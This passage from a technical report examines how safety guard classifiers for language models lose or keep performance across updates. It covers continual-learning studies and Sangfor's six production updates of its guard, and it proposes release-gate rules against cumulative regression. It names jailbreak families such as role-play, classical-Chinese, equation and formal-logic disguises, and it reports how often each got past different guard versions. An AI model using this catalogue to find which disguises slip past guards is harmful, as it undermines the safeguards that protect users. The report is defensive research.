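*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these methods on a task that resembles a guard model's. A malware detector also makes a yes-or-no decision, faces attackers who adapt, and needs frequent updates.

Ghiani and colleagues used two collections of Android apps. ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. TESSERACT covers 2014 to 2018 and has more than three times as many apps. The main detector was a small neural network whose input showed which of several thousand characteristics each app had. They divided the apps into three-month periods, updated the detector on each period in turn, and held out a fifth of the apps for testing. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

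After each update, the new version was compared with the previous one on test apps from every period so far. "Newly missed" in the table is the negative flip rate for malware. "Naive" means fine-tuning on the newest period alone.

| Method | ELSA, newly missed | ELSA, recall | TESSERACT, newly missed | TESSERACT, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| EWC | 3.38% | 83.9% | 2.93% | 84.9% |
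| Replay, 200 stored apps | 2.76% | 83.2% | 2.28% | 85.7% |
| LwF | 1.48% | 84.5% | 1.87% | 84.6% |
| PCT | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| Cumulative | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

On ELSA, PCT broke about a third as many malware detections as naive fine-tuning. It did as well as cumulative retraining without using any old apps. It also reduced the share of legitimate apps newly flagged as malware from 0.48% to 0.13%. On TESSERACT, cumulative retraining was better, with under a third of PCT's flips and recall 11 points higher.

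PCT's recall on TESSERACT was also 3.6 points below that of naive fine-tuning. The formula suggests that this is because the penalty also pulled the new version towards the old version's mistakes. Ghiani and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5, so the penalty had a weight of 1.5 on cases the old version got right and 1 on cases it got wrong. Their tests fit this explanation, since raising α reduced flips but also lowered F1. LwF looks like the better choice on this dataset, with nearly the same flip rate as PCT and almost no loss of recall.

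A low flip rate can be misleading. A detector that never changes has no flips, but it also learns nothing, so a team has to look at flips and recall together.

PCT reduced recall much more in a deeper network that read each app's sequence of instructions. Compared with naive fine-tuning, it cut the share of malware newly missed per update from 7.08% to 3.35%, but recall fell from 76.3% to 63.9%. Cumulative retraining had a flip rate of 2.91% and a recall of 85.2%. A language-model guard is a far larger deep network, so a team should measure the loss of recall on its own guard before adopting the PCT penalty.

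EWC may have performed poorly only because λ, which Ghiani and colleagues set to 0.001, was too small to have any effect. That would explain why its flip rate and recall were almost the same as those of naive fine-tuning. Enlarging replay's store to as many as 1,000 apps cut flips by nearly half, so the small store probably hurt replay's results.

In a separate test, the detector learned to recognise 100 malware families, ten at a time. None of the methods that use less compute than cumulative retraining came close to it at keeping correct predictions correct. On average, 7.7% of cases flipped from right to wrong with replay, 7.2% with replay plus PCT, and 1.5% with cumulative retraining.

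### Flips on apps from later periods

Ghiani and colleagues also tested each update on apps from later periods, which neither version had seen in training. The results are direct evidence about unfamiliar inputs, and they reflect real changes in malware over time rather than a test set designed to be difficult.

| Method | ELSA, newly missed | ELSA, recall | TESSERACT, newly missed | TESSERACT, recall |
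|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.08% | 79.3% | 2.09% | 70.8% |
| LwF | 1.36% | 79.2% | 1.01% | 66.5% |
| PCT | 0.84% | 78.5% | 0.76% | 61.9% |
| Cumulative | 1.46% | 80.5% | 1.04% | 71.1% |

Naive updates to the ELSA detector broke about as many detections in later periods as in earlier ones. In the later periods, the updated detector missed malware that the old version had caught without training on any samples from those periods. PCT alone reduced these lost detections to 0.84%, and PCT combined with EWC or a similar penalty on weights reduced them to between 0.90% and 0.98%. An update can therefore worsen performance on unfamiliar inputs, and a training penalty can limit the damage.

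Each figure averages the period just learned with all the later ones, so the figures don't measure future periods alone. With ELSA's 12 periods, the current period gets a little over a quarter of the weight if every update counts equally.

PCT also traded recall for stability on TESSERACT. The share of later malware that it stopped detecting after each update was 1.3 points lower than with naive fine-tuning, but its recall on that malware was 8.9 points lower. Ghiani and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest that preventing flips matters less where malware quickly becomes obsolete. Old jailbreak prompts stay usable, so a guard team has good reason to care about flips, but it also needs recall on new attacks.

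### Restarting, continuing and averaging

A team with all its old data must still choose whether to retrain from the base model, as one product in the next section does every round, or continue from the deployed version. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, using RoBERTa, an older language model that they fine-tuned as a text classifier. Two of their datasets contain requests to virtual assistants, and the third contains news articles. For each dataset, they trained an old version on part of the data, added more data of the same kind, and trained a new version on all of it. The table gives accuracy followed by the negative flip rate.

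| New version | General assistant | Banking assistant | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted from the base model | 83.4%, 3.3% | 86.2%, 3.0% | 88.0%, 3.4% |
| Continued from the old version | 83.2%, 2.8% | 86.3%, 1.6% | 88.3%, 2.4% |
| Continued, then averaged with the old version | 83.4%, 1.4% | 85.5%, 0.8% | 88.0%, 1.5% |

Restarting produced the most flips on all three datasets, although the accuracies were nearly equal. Continuing from the old version produced fewer, and averaging the new version with the old one roughly halved those that remained. This averaging lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the banking data and by little or nothing on the others. Averaging several new versions trained with different seeds, and then averaging the result with the old one, reduced flips further. With four new versions, the flip rates on the three datasets were 0.9%, 0.6% and 1.1%.

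An advantage of averaging over training penalties is that the team can choose α after training. If users complain about broken requests, the team can move the weights closer to the old version without retraining. But averaging works only if the two versions' weights are close enough. In Schumann and colleagues' main example, the restarted version ended up three times as far from the old one as the continued version did, and most blends of the old and restarted weights were inaccurate. A team that restarts from the base every round therefore can't rely on averaging to repair its flips.

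The benefit was less reliable when the update added new classes. On the news data, the averaged version had a flip rate of 3.6%, about the same as the restarted version's 3.5%. The benefit may be similarly unreliable when an update adds a new category of harm to a guard model.

EWC did much better here than in the malware study, with flip rates of 1.2% to 1.6%. The training set in these tests included all the old data, and Schumann and colleagues tuned EWC's strength.

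### Keeping a chat model's refusals

The largest measured effects come from chat models. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on an ordinary task, as a company's customer might. The task was school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or programming. They then used Llama Guard 3 to judge how often harmful prompts from three test sets succeeded.

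| Method | After mathematics | After sentiment | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

DER and A-GEM used stored safety examples equal to 5% of the new data (250 examples for mathematics). They almost eliminated the damage, and the model still learned the new task. With DER, it solved 22.0% of the mathematics test, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. EWC again preserved old behaviour least well, and it also reduced the programming score from 20.7% to 8.5%. In a harder version of the mathematics experiment, where a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, reducing DER's store from 250 examples to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

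LwF did well without any stored examples when 10% of the examples in the mathematics data were harmful, with attacks succeeding 2.7% of the time. At 20%, attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for DER. LwF penalises differences between the old and new versions only on the new data, so on a harmful example the penalty discourages the response that the label teaches. A guard team could have the same problem if many of the reports it trains on have wrong labels.

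DER's drawback was that the model refused more harmless prompts that looked dangerous. In the test with 10% harmful data, the model trained on mathematics refused 14.4% of them, compared with 3.0% with LwF and 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the extra safety data. The contents of DER's store may also matter, since it held only unsafe prompts and their refusals. A guard's store should also include harmless prompts, for the same reason that DARWIN's updates did.

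These results show that a small store can preserve a broad behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. They are weaker evidence that it can preserve a guard's boundary between harmful and acceptable prompts, which depends on many finer distinctions. The new tasks also had little to do with safety, whereas a guard update usually changes the task that the team wants to preserve.

### Does a change in outputs predict forgetting?

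A team could try to estimate how much an update has damaged old behaviour, before running any old tests, by measuring how much the model's outputs on the new data have changed. Two papers from 2025 disagree about whether this works.

The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input,

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old(y) · ln(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. It is zero if the two versions assign the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. If a guard's probability of "harmful" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The calculation needs neither labels nor old data.

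In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this divergence, averaged over the new task's inputs, predicts forgetting well. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and changes in internal activations explained 52% to 55%. In experiments with a three-billion-parameter language model, the divergence explained 71%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 0.96 as a general result, but it comes from the small-network experiment.

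The weak result for activations is a mild reason for caution about Hossain and colleagues' FW-SSR, which penalises internal movement. The two are not directly comparable, though, because FW-SSR protects chosen directions and the toy experiment measured total movement.

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to explain why reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers someone else supplied. In RL, it generates its own answers and learns from those that earn a reward. It already considered these answers fairly likely, so learning from them changes its outputs less. To check this explanation, they worked out which correct labels in the toy task would require the smallest divergence from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

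Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting, in models of up to eight billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge test, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks, including two safety benchmarks, by 38.5. RL raised the score by 14.6 points and left the other tasks unchanged. But the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. They attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own current answers. An explicit penalty on divergence made little difference in most of their comparisons, but supervised fine-tuning prevented most of the forgetting when the model regenerated the training answers before each pass through the data.

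Both groups recommend training on the model's own answers, but they disagree about whether a single number can replace a test of old abilities. An R² of 0.71 on one language model, with contrary results on others, is too little evidence to justify skipping that test.

Both findings are also harder to apply to guards. A chat model can answer a question correctly in many ways, so it can learn from an answer close to what it would have written. A guard that outputs only "yes" or "no" has one correct answer, the same one a human labeller would give. Training a guard on its own correct answers would also teach it about new attacks very slowly, because if it gives the right verdict on a prompt 1% of the time, only one sample in 100 is useful. A guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict could benefit more.

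An update that teaches a guard to block an attack it used to allow has to change the guard's outputs on that attack, so the divergence can be large for a good reason. If the probability of "harmful" rises from 0.05 to 0.95 on every new prompt, for example, the divergence is about 2.65, however well the guard has kept its other behaviour. The measure is more useful for comparing candidate updates that block the new attack equally well, where a lower divergence might be a reason to test one candidate first.

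### Certifying a region of weights

All the methods described so far reduce forgetting but don't guarantee a limit on it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee that holds before anyone has seen the update, so that a team would not have to repeat the old validation after each update.

One team gives each weight a permitted range around its old value and proves that every set of weights within these ranges meets a minimum accuracy on the old task. The team can then train the update with any method, and it moves any weight that ends up outside its range to the nearest permitted value.

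To illustrate the proof, suppose a classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and flags anything above zero. If no weight may move by more than r, the total for an input x can change by at most r · Σ|x_i|. An example with a total of 2.0 and Σ|x_i| = 40 will therefore stay flagged as long as r is below 0.05. Repeating this calculation across a test sample gives the number of cases that stay correct for any weights in the box of allowed weights. An optimiser then makes the box as large as it can while keeping that number high enough, because a larger box leaves more room to learn.

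Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried this on content moderation. They trained a single linear layer on text embeddings from five existing models to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset. They certified a box of allowed weights for that layer, then updated the layer on five other datasets, including hateful tweets and hate speech written with emoji. For every combination of embedding model and new dataset, they could guarantee a non-trivial minimum for balanced accuracy on Jigsaw. The limits on the weights sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset, though some combinations matched or beat an EWC baseline.

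The guarantee applies only to the kind of data that the team sampled. Turning a result on a finite sample into a claim about future inputs requires a statistical correction. For ordinary accuracy, the true value is at least the certified sample value minus

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

with probability 1 − β, where N is the number of held-out examples. At 95% confidence this is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 points for 10,000. The formula assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the future inputs. Prompts from an attacker who invents a new disguise do not come from that distribution, so a certificate based on Jigsaw comments gives no lower limit for accuracy on jailbreaks.

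It also constrains only average accuracy, so some verdicts can still flip. The calculation identifies particular stored cases that no permitted update can break, and a team could in principle list them. For other inputs from the same source, it guarantees only average accuracy.

The method is not yet a practical way to certify a fine-tune of a whole billion-parameter guard. The bounds become looser as they pass through more layers, and in a deep network they may allow almost no change to the early layers. The moderation experiment avoided this problem by leaving the embedding models untouched. The method could therefore suit a small classifier, such as Fomin's probes, on top of a fixed model.

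### Protection depends on the examples

Most of these methods compare the new version with the old one on a set of examples, and the choice of examples largely determines which old behaviour stays intact.

| Method | Examples that guide the protection |
|---|---|
| Replay, DER and A-GEM | A store of old cases |
| Cumulative retraining | All the old cases |
| EWC | Old cases, used once to find the important weights |
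| LwF and PCT | The new cases, with the old version's outputs |
| Certified region | A sample from the old task |
| Weight averaging | None, except to choose α |

The malware results offer a rough test of this. If protection is strongest near the examples, cumulative retraining should work best on earlier periods, because it trains on all of them. LwF and PCT use only the newest period, so they should work better on later periods, which probably resemble it more.

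Ghiani and colleagues' figures fit that prediction on both datasets. On TESSERACT, cumulative retraining newly missed 0.54% of malware in the periods up to the update and 1.04% in the later test. The rate fell from 1.75% to 0.76% for PCT and from 1.87% to 1.01% for LwF. The changes on ELSA were smaller but in the same directions. The pattern remains after allowing for lower recall on later malware, which leaves fewer detections to break. Naive fine-tuning also broke less on later periods than on earlier ones, so the newest data itself probably accounts for part of the effect.

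Protection can therefore extend beyond the examples to similar inputs. Malware from the next quarter shares much of its code and behaviour with this quarter's. A new jailbreak technique may have much less in common with the training set, and none of these studies tested a guard against a new technique.

Weight averaging could be an exception because it pulls the whole network back towards the old version, including its responses to inputs for which the team has no examples. In a linear classifier, averaging the weights averages the scores on every input. In a deep network this is only approximately true, and only if the two versions are close together. Averaging would also bring back some of the old version's mistakes. Schumann and colleagues tested it only on text like the training data, so its effect on unfamiliar attacks is unknown. A guard team could measure that effect with a single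 fine-tuning run, by blending the result with the old weights at several values of α and testing each blend on attack families that neither version was trained on.

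## What happened to one guard model over six production updates?

The security company Sangfor retrains its guard from the base model for every new threat. It did this six times on a live product between April and June 2026, and in August Ming and colleagues published the scores of all seven versions. They tested every version on every threat, including threats that version had not yet been trained on, so the results are unusually direct evidence of how frequent updates affect performance on unfamiliar inputs. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, which sells the guard.

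The guard is a fine-tune of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its starting version, v0, went live on March 30 after training on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. A system of AI agents called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails) then produced v1 to v6, each adding coverage of one more threat.

| Version | Threat added | What was unfamiliar | Harmful test cases | Harmless test cases |
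|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | Form | 1,039 | 898 |
| v2 | False claims about which country a place belongs to | Content | 2,034 | 1,795 |
| v3 | Dangerous safety advice | Content | 128 | 56 |
| v4 | Help with gambling | Content | 357 | 399 |
| v5 | Role-play jailbreaks | Form | 1,260 | 643 |
| v6 | Requests disguised as equations | Form | 413 | 497 |

The harmless cases closely resemble the harmful ones. In the set on safety advice, one harmful text tells people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. Its harmless counterpart tells them to open the windows and leave. The test cases come mostly from live traffic, and those that the deployed guard got wrong are overrepresented, so early versions probably score lower on them than on typical traffic of the same kind.

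### One round, from a missed prompt to a new version

In the v4 round on gambling, for example, SESG detected prompts getting past the guard, and Sangfor's blue team, its defensive security staff, confirmed the problem. The team then wrote that text coaching or encouraging betting is harmful, while text analysing gambling for regulators or warning against it is acceptable, even if the vocabulary is the same. It attached at least 30 real examples.

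From this description, one agent generated about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. For a new disguise, such as classical Chinese, the agent instead rewrote plain prompts from a pool of more than 100,000 and kept their labels. Another agent checked the labels against the team's boundary between harmful and harmless.

That second agent also used the deployed guard's errors to decide which examples to keep. It ran the guard eight times on each example and called the example hard if the guard was wrong in any run or if its average confidence was 0.8 or lower. It kept every hard example and some easy ones, up to half the number of hard examples on the side the guard handled better and up to a quarter on the side it handled worse.

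In the gambling round, 2,080 of the 4,000 examples were hard. Sangfor's totals imply that about 1,520 of these were harmful and 560 harmless, since the guard mostly erred by letting gambling through. The agent would then have added about 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, bringing the total to 2,740.

Leaving out the easy examples made the guard less accurate. When Ming and colleagues trained on the hard gambling examples alone, the guard wrongly blocked 8.8% of the harmless test cases, compared with 1.5% under the full recipe, and F1 fell from 98.6 to 90.1. (F1 is in percentage points throughout this section.) They report a similar loss for role-play, from 98.4 to 89.4, but the recall and false positive rate they give for that run imply an F1 of about 93.6, so the 89.4 may be a copying error.

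Finally, SESG discarded the deployed model and fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B on all the data it had retained so far. That data probably includes v0's 200,000 records, in which case each round adds about 1% to the training data.

### The release gate

SESG tests each new version on the new threat and on held-out cases from every threat it learned earlier. It then follows three rules.

| Result | Action |
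|---|---|
| F1 on the new threat is below 90 | Generate new training data |
| F1 on the new threat is at least 95, and no earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points from the previous version | Release |
| Anything else | Run a corrective stage, then test again |

The corrective stage is reinforcement learning on the data from all the threats so far. The guard produces eight answers to each prompt and learns from a reward based mainly on whether the label is right. Training penalizes missed harm more than false alarms and gives the most weight to the prompts the guard gets wrong most often. If the corrected version still fails, the round returns to data generation. If it fails again after the data is regenerated, SESG refers the threat to people.

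Two of the six rounds, v1 and v5, needed the corrective stage. In both, the model had scored between 90 and 95 on the new threat. No version in the published series failed because it had become worse on an earlier threat.

A normal round takes about 16 hours: 2 hours of human work, 5 to generate the data, 3 to filter it and 6 to train. The corrective stage adds about 8 hours. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle three or four threats a month at most. Over the two months, 15 threats required an update and SESG resolved 14, or roughly one every four days. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, which then went to the human team.

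Ming and colleagues also tried AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when a prompt looks unlike its training data. It did fairly well on the disguises, but its detector never flagged the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, because their wording was ordinary. AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 on the territorial claims, slightly below v0. A team that relies on such a detector to decide when to retest its guard would probably miss new kinds of harm expressed in ordinary language.

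### Threats the guard had already learned

The table gives each version's F1 on each threat. Italics mark scores on threats the version had not yet been trained on.

| Threat | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | *72.7* | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Territorial claims | *21.6* | *24.6* | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Safety advice | *61.0* | *71.3* | *70.0* | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
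| Gambling | *52.4* | *58.1* | *55.5* | *60.0* | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | *84.1* | *86.8* | *84.8* | *87.1* | *87.3* | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Equations | *58.0* | *57.4* | *62.9* | *64.7* | *66.6* | *68.7* | 97.0 |

The guard retained what it had learned about each threat. The largest drop between consecutive versions was 0.8 points, for gambling at v6, and the average absolute change was 0.4 points. This agrees with the malware results for cumulative retraining, which is essentially what SESG does.

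The picture is less steady on attacks from outside Sangfor's own traffic. Ming and colleagues reproduced a published classical-Chinese attack called CC-BOS and used it to write 500 harmful prompts. This set has no harmless cases, so recall R follows directly from F1:

R = F1 / (2 − F1)

with F1 as a fraction. By this formula, v3 caught 474 of the 500 prompts, v4 caught 449 and v5 caught 435. Over the same two updates, the score on Sangfor's own classical-Chinese test rose by 0.9 points. The guard had therefore become noticeably weaker against one version of a disguise it had supposedly learned, and the test drawn from its own traffic gave no sign of it.

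### General benchmarks

Six public benchmarks cover broader moderation in English and Chinese.

| Benchmark | v0 | Lowest later score | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.3 | 86.3 (v5) | 88.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.5 | 85.8 (v2) | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 79.7 | 80.9 (v2) | 82.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77.0 | 73.8 (v4) | 76.8 |
| CHi-S | 88.5 | 88.5 (v2) | 91.6 |
| S-Eval | 93.7 | 91.1 (v2) | 94.7 |

Between v0 and v6, five scores rose and the sixth barely changed, so Ming and colleagues reasonably conclude that the guard kept its general ability. But comparing only those two versions misses a temporary drop. On the OpenAI moderation benchmark, F1 fell from 77.8 to 73.8 at v4, which added gambling, then recovered to 77.0 at v5. Customers using v4 therefore had a guard that did worse on that benchmark than the one it replaced. Ming and colleagues do not explain the drop, and they report only F1, so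 the guard could have missed more harm, raised more false alarms, or both.

They also repeated the whole sequence on three other base models with two to eight billion parameters. Every final version scored at least 95.6 on all six threats, and no general benchmark score ended more than 1.7 points below its starting value. This is good evidence that the recipe works on more than one model. The published scores for these repeats cover only the first and last versions, so we can't tell from them whether dips like the one at v4 are common.

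In the repeats, results on unfamiliar inputs carried over poorly to a new base model. Before the six updates, the production guard scored 61.0 on dangerous safety advice and 72.7 on classical Chinese. A guard trained on the same data but built on a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 35.9 on the first and 90.2 on the second.

### Threats the guard had not yet reached

The italic scores are the closest this study comes to testing the report's central question. Each new threat's test set is out-of-distribution for every earlier version, and Sangfor could test those versions on it because the company had kept them.

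Scores on threats the guard had not yet been trained on changed by an average of 3.1 points from one version to the next, about seven times as much as scores on learned threats. This is partly because scores on learned threats were near 99 and had little room to move. Of the 15 changes on threats not yet learned, 11 were gains and 4 were losses. The largest was a gain of 10.3 points on safety advice at v1, but that test has only 184 cases, so its sampling error is large. By the time the guard was trained on a threat, its score on that threat was always higher than v0's.

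Results changed more on the separate sets of reproduced attacks. Of 500 prompts from LogicBreak, an attack that turns requests into formal logic, v1 caught 321 and v2 caught 274. Sangfor had trained v2 on false territorial claims, which have no obvious connection to formal logic.

With frequent updates, performance on unfamiliar inputs improved, if anything, rather than steadily declining. But scores often changed by several points from one version to the next, and nobody could have predicted the direction from the learned threats. Some of this change may come from retraining itself, since guards trained on identical data with different random seeds can differ widely on unfamiliar prompts. Ming and colleagues report one run of each version, so their results can't separate the effect of the new data from that of chance. Training v4 twice from different seeds would have given a first estimate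 of the effect of chance.

In the v5 round, the candidate scored 93.46 on role-play after ordinary fine-tuning, just short of the release condition, so SESG ran the corrective stage. Ming and colleagues report the scores before and after that stage.

| Threat | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 93.76 | 96.41 |
| Territorial claims | 97.62 | 98.99 |
| Safety advice | 97.59 | 99.21 |
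| Gambling | 97.03 | 99.03 |
| Role-play | 93.46 | 98.44 |
| Equations (not yet learned) | 73.19 | 68.67 |

Correction raised v5's score on every threat the guard had learned but lowered it on equations, the one threat it had not seen. On the evidence available to the gate, the corrected version was better in every respect. Correction removed most of v5's accidental gain on equations, but the released version still did slightly better on them than v4, which it replaced.

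The corrective stage may have fitted the guard more closely to the threats in its training data at the expense of others. Only one comparison supports this explanation, and the v1 round is evidence against it, because correction there raised the score on dangerous safety advice, which was also unseen at the time, from 69.35 to 71.29. A team that adds a corrective stage should still test for this effect, ideally on a few attack families that it keeps out of training.

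### What the gate leaves out

Sangfor tracked the general benchmarks, but the gate's stated conditions don't include them. A version that lost 20 points on the OpenAI moderation benchmark would still have met every written requirement. Adding the benchmarks to the gate would be easy, because they already exist and take little time to run.

The gate also relies on F1, which can stay high despite a high false positive rate when most of the test cases are harmful. On the role-play set, a guard that caught all 1,260 harmful prompts could wrongly block 132 of the 643 harmless ones, about a fifth, and still reach an F1 of 95. v0 failed in a similar way, blocking 67% of harmless role-play with an F1 of 84.1. Separate limits for recall and the false positive rate would prevent this problem.

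An allowance of five F1 points can also permit a larger drop in recall. If F1 falls from 99 to 94 entirely because the model misses more harmful prompts, recall falls from 98% to 89%. For the territorial claims, roughly 190 more of the 2,034 harmful prompts would get through.

### How small losses add up

The most serious weakness is that the gate measures each loss against the previous version. A release that loses four points passes, and its lower score then becomes the standard for the next one. If a threat enters at a score of s and every later release uses the full allowance, its score after n more releases can be as low as

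s − 5n

A fixed reference would keep the limit at s − 5 after every release. The table shows both rules applied to classical Chinese, which started at 96.7.

| Version | Actual F1 | Lowest allowed by Sangfor's gate | Lowest allowed with v1 as a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 96.7 | – | – |
| v2 | 96.1 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| v3 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 |
| v4 | 95.2 | 81.7 | 91.7 |
| v5 | 96.4 | 76.7 | 91.7 |
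| v6 | 96.2 | 71.7 | 91.7 |

The third column assumes that every release from v2 onwards loses the full five points. By v6, the gate would have allowed a score of 71.7, below v0's 72.7, so the guard could have lost all its improvement on classical Chinese without failing a release test.

Nothing like this happened, and SESG's training method makes it less likely. Every version starts from the same base model and is trained on all the retained data, so damage to one version's weights does not pass to the next. The risk is greater for a team that keeps fine-tuning the deployed guard.

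Even so, small losses had begun to add up. The classical-Chinese score fell at v2, v3 and v4, and the uncorrected v5 would have lowered it again to 93.8. That is 2.9 points below v1 but only 1.5 below v4, well within the allowance. SESG ran the corrective stage only because role-play had missed its target. If role-play had scored 95, the uncorrected v5 would have passed the gate with a classical-Chinese score below the 95 required when that threat was first added.

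Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. Many drug trials test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. A slightly inferior drug can pass such a trial and become the comparison for the next drug, so that effectiveness declines over several generations (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*).

The same thing can happen with classifiers. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic classifier. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (recall) nor specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell by more than 0.05 and at least one of them improved. Each update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which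 one fell, so each was acceptable but every pair of updates left both measures lower.

When the policy compared each proposal only with the last approved version, it accepted about nine replacements on average, and sensitivity ended at 0.715, versus 0.788 for the unchanged original. When the policy required a proposal to be acceptable against every earlier approved version, it accepted about one replacement, and sensitivity ended at 0.778.

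### Choosing a fixed reference

The obvious remedy, comparing every release with the original version, can still let later gains be lost. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing each proposal only with the original led to 42 approved replacements on average, because almost anything beat such a weak starting point, and sensitivity ended at 0.749. Comparing with all earlier approved versions gave 0.799. For Sangfor's guard, using v0 as the reference for classical Chinese would allow a fall to 67.7.

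In its December 2024 guidance on getting planned changes to AI medical devices authorised in advance, the US FDA recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the last modified version. It also asks manufacturers to describe the cumulative impact of all the planned changes. The current version of the guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

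A guard team could do something similar for each threat and each general benchmark. The reference for a learned threat would be the version that first passed the gate on it, and the reference for a general benchmark would be v0. The team would keep the comparison with the previous version as well, since it catches sudden drops. To protect later improvements, it could also require

new score ≥ best earlier score − m

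where m is the allowance. For a single score, this is the same as comparing with every earlier version.

If this rule had covered the six learned threats and the six general benchmarks, with m set to three points, it would have stopped only v4, because of the drop on the OpenAI moderation benchmark. If it had also covered the CC-BOS prompts, it would have stopped v5 too. F1 on those prompts fell by 2.7 points at v4 and by 1.6 at v5. Each drop would have passed a three-point test against the previous version, but together they left v5 4.3 points below v3.

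However, the best earlier score may be partly luck. If v3 came from an unusually lucky training run, later versions would have to meet a standard that the recipe cannot reliably reach, and the standard would rise with every lucky run. A team can reduce this problem by raising the reference only after a fresh set of prompts confirms the improvement. Stricter comparison also slows the approval of good updates. In a simulation where every proposed update was a real improvement, this delay lowered average sensitivity over the whole period to 0.753 under Feng and colleagues' strictest policy, against 0.771 when updates were compared with the last version. Part of the delay came from the policy's tighter statistical tests.

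If Sangfor changed its policy on gambling and relabelled the test cases, v4's old score could no longer serve as a reference for later versions. The company would have to run v4 again on the new labels, which is possible only if it still has v4's weights, template and threshold.

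## What belongs in a regression suite, and how large must it be?

Sangfor's release gate covered only the threats the guard had been trained on. A team that wants wider protection needs several kinds of test case, because each detects a different kind of damage.

| Part of the suite | What new failures there would mean | Who may see the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the team has already fixed, with variants | An old bug has returned | Everyone |
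| Small functional tests | The guard has lost a particular skill | Everyone |
| Acceptable traffic in its natural mix | Users will meet more wrong blocks | Labellers only |
| Other languages, long inputs and conversations | One format has suffered more than the rest | Everyone |
| Attack families kept out of all training | The guard copes worse with unfamiliar attacks | Labellers only |

### Failures the team has already fixed

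Each failure the team fixes should become a permanent test case. The original prompt is a weak test by itself because the guard may have learned its exact wording. The team should therefore add variants such as paraphrases, misspellings and translations.

Variants need checking because a small edit can change the correct label. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) filters generated variants with a model that tests whether one text implies another, and requires the implication to hold in both directions. Checking only one direction could let a variant drop important context. If "How do I pick the lock on my own front door?" becomes "How do I pick a lock?", the new version doesn't contradict the old one, but it loses the detail that made the request clearly acceptable. The filter also rejects variants that read unnaturally. A guard team should probably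 omit that step for harmful prompts, since attackers use odd spellings on purpose.

The variants should also change the request, not just the disguise. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. They found that the published prompts for one attack, which appends a machine-optimised suffix to a harmful request, nearly all shared the same underlying request. A detector could do well on them by recognising that request, so the researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests. Ming and colleagues apply a similar check to Sangfor's training data. A new disguise must appear across ten categories of harm, and 20% to 30% of the harmless examples must be easy to mistake for harmful ones.

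### One skill at a time

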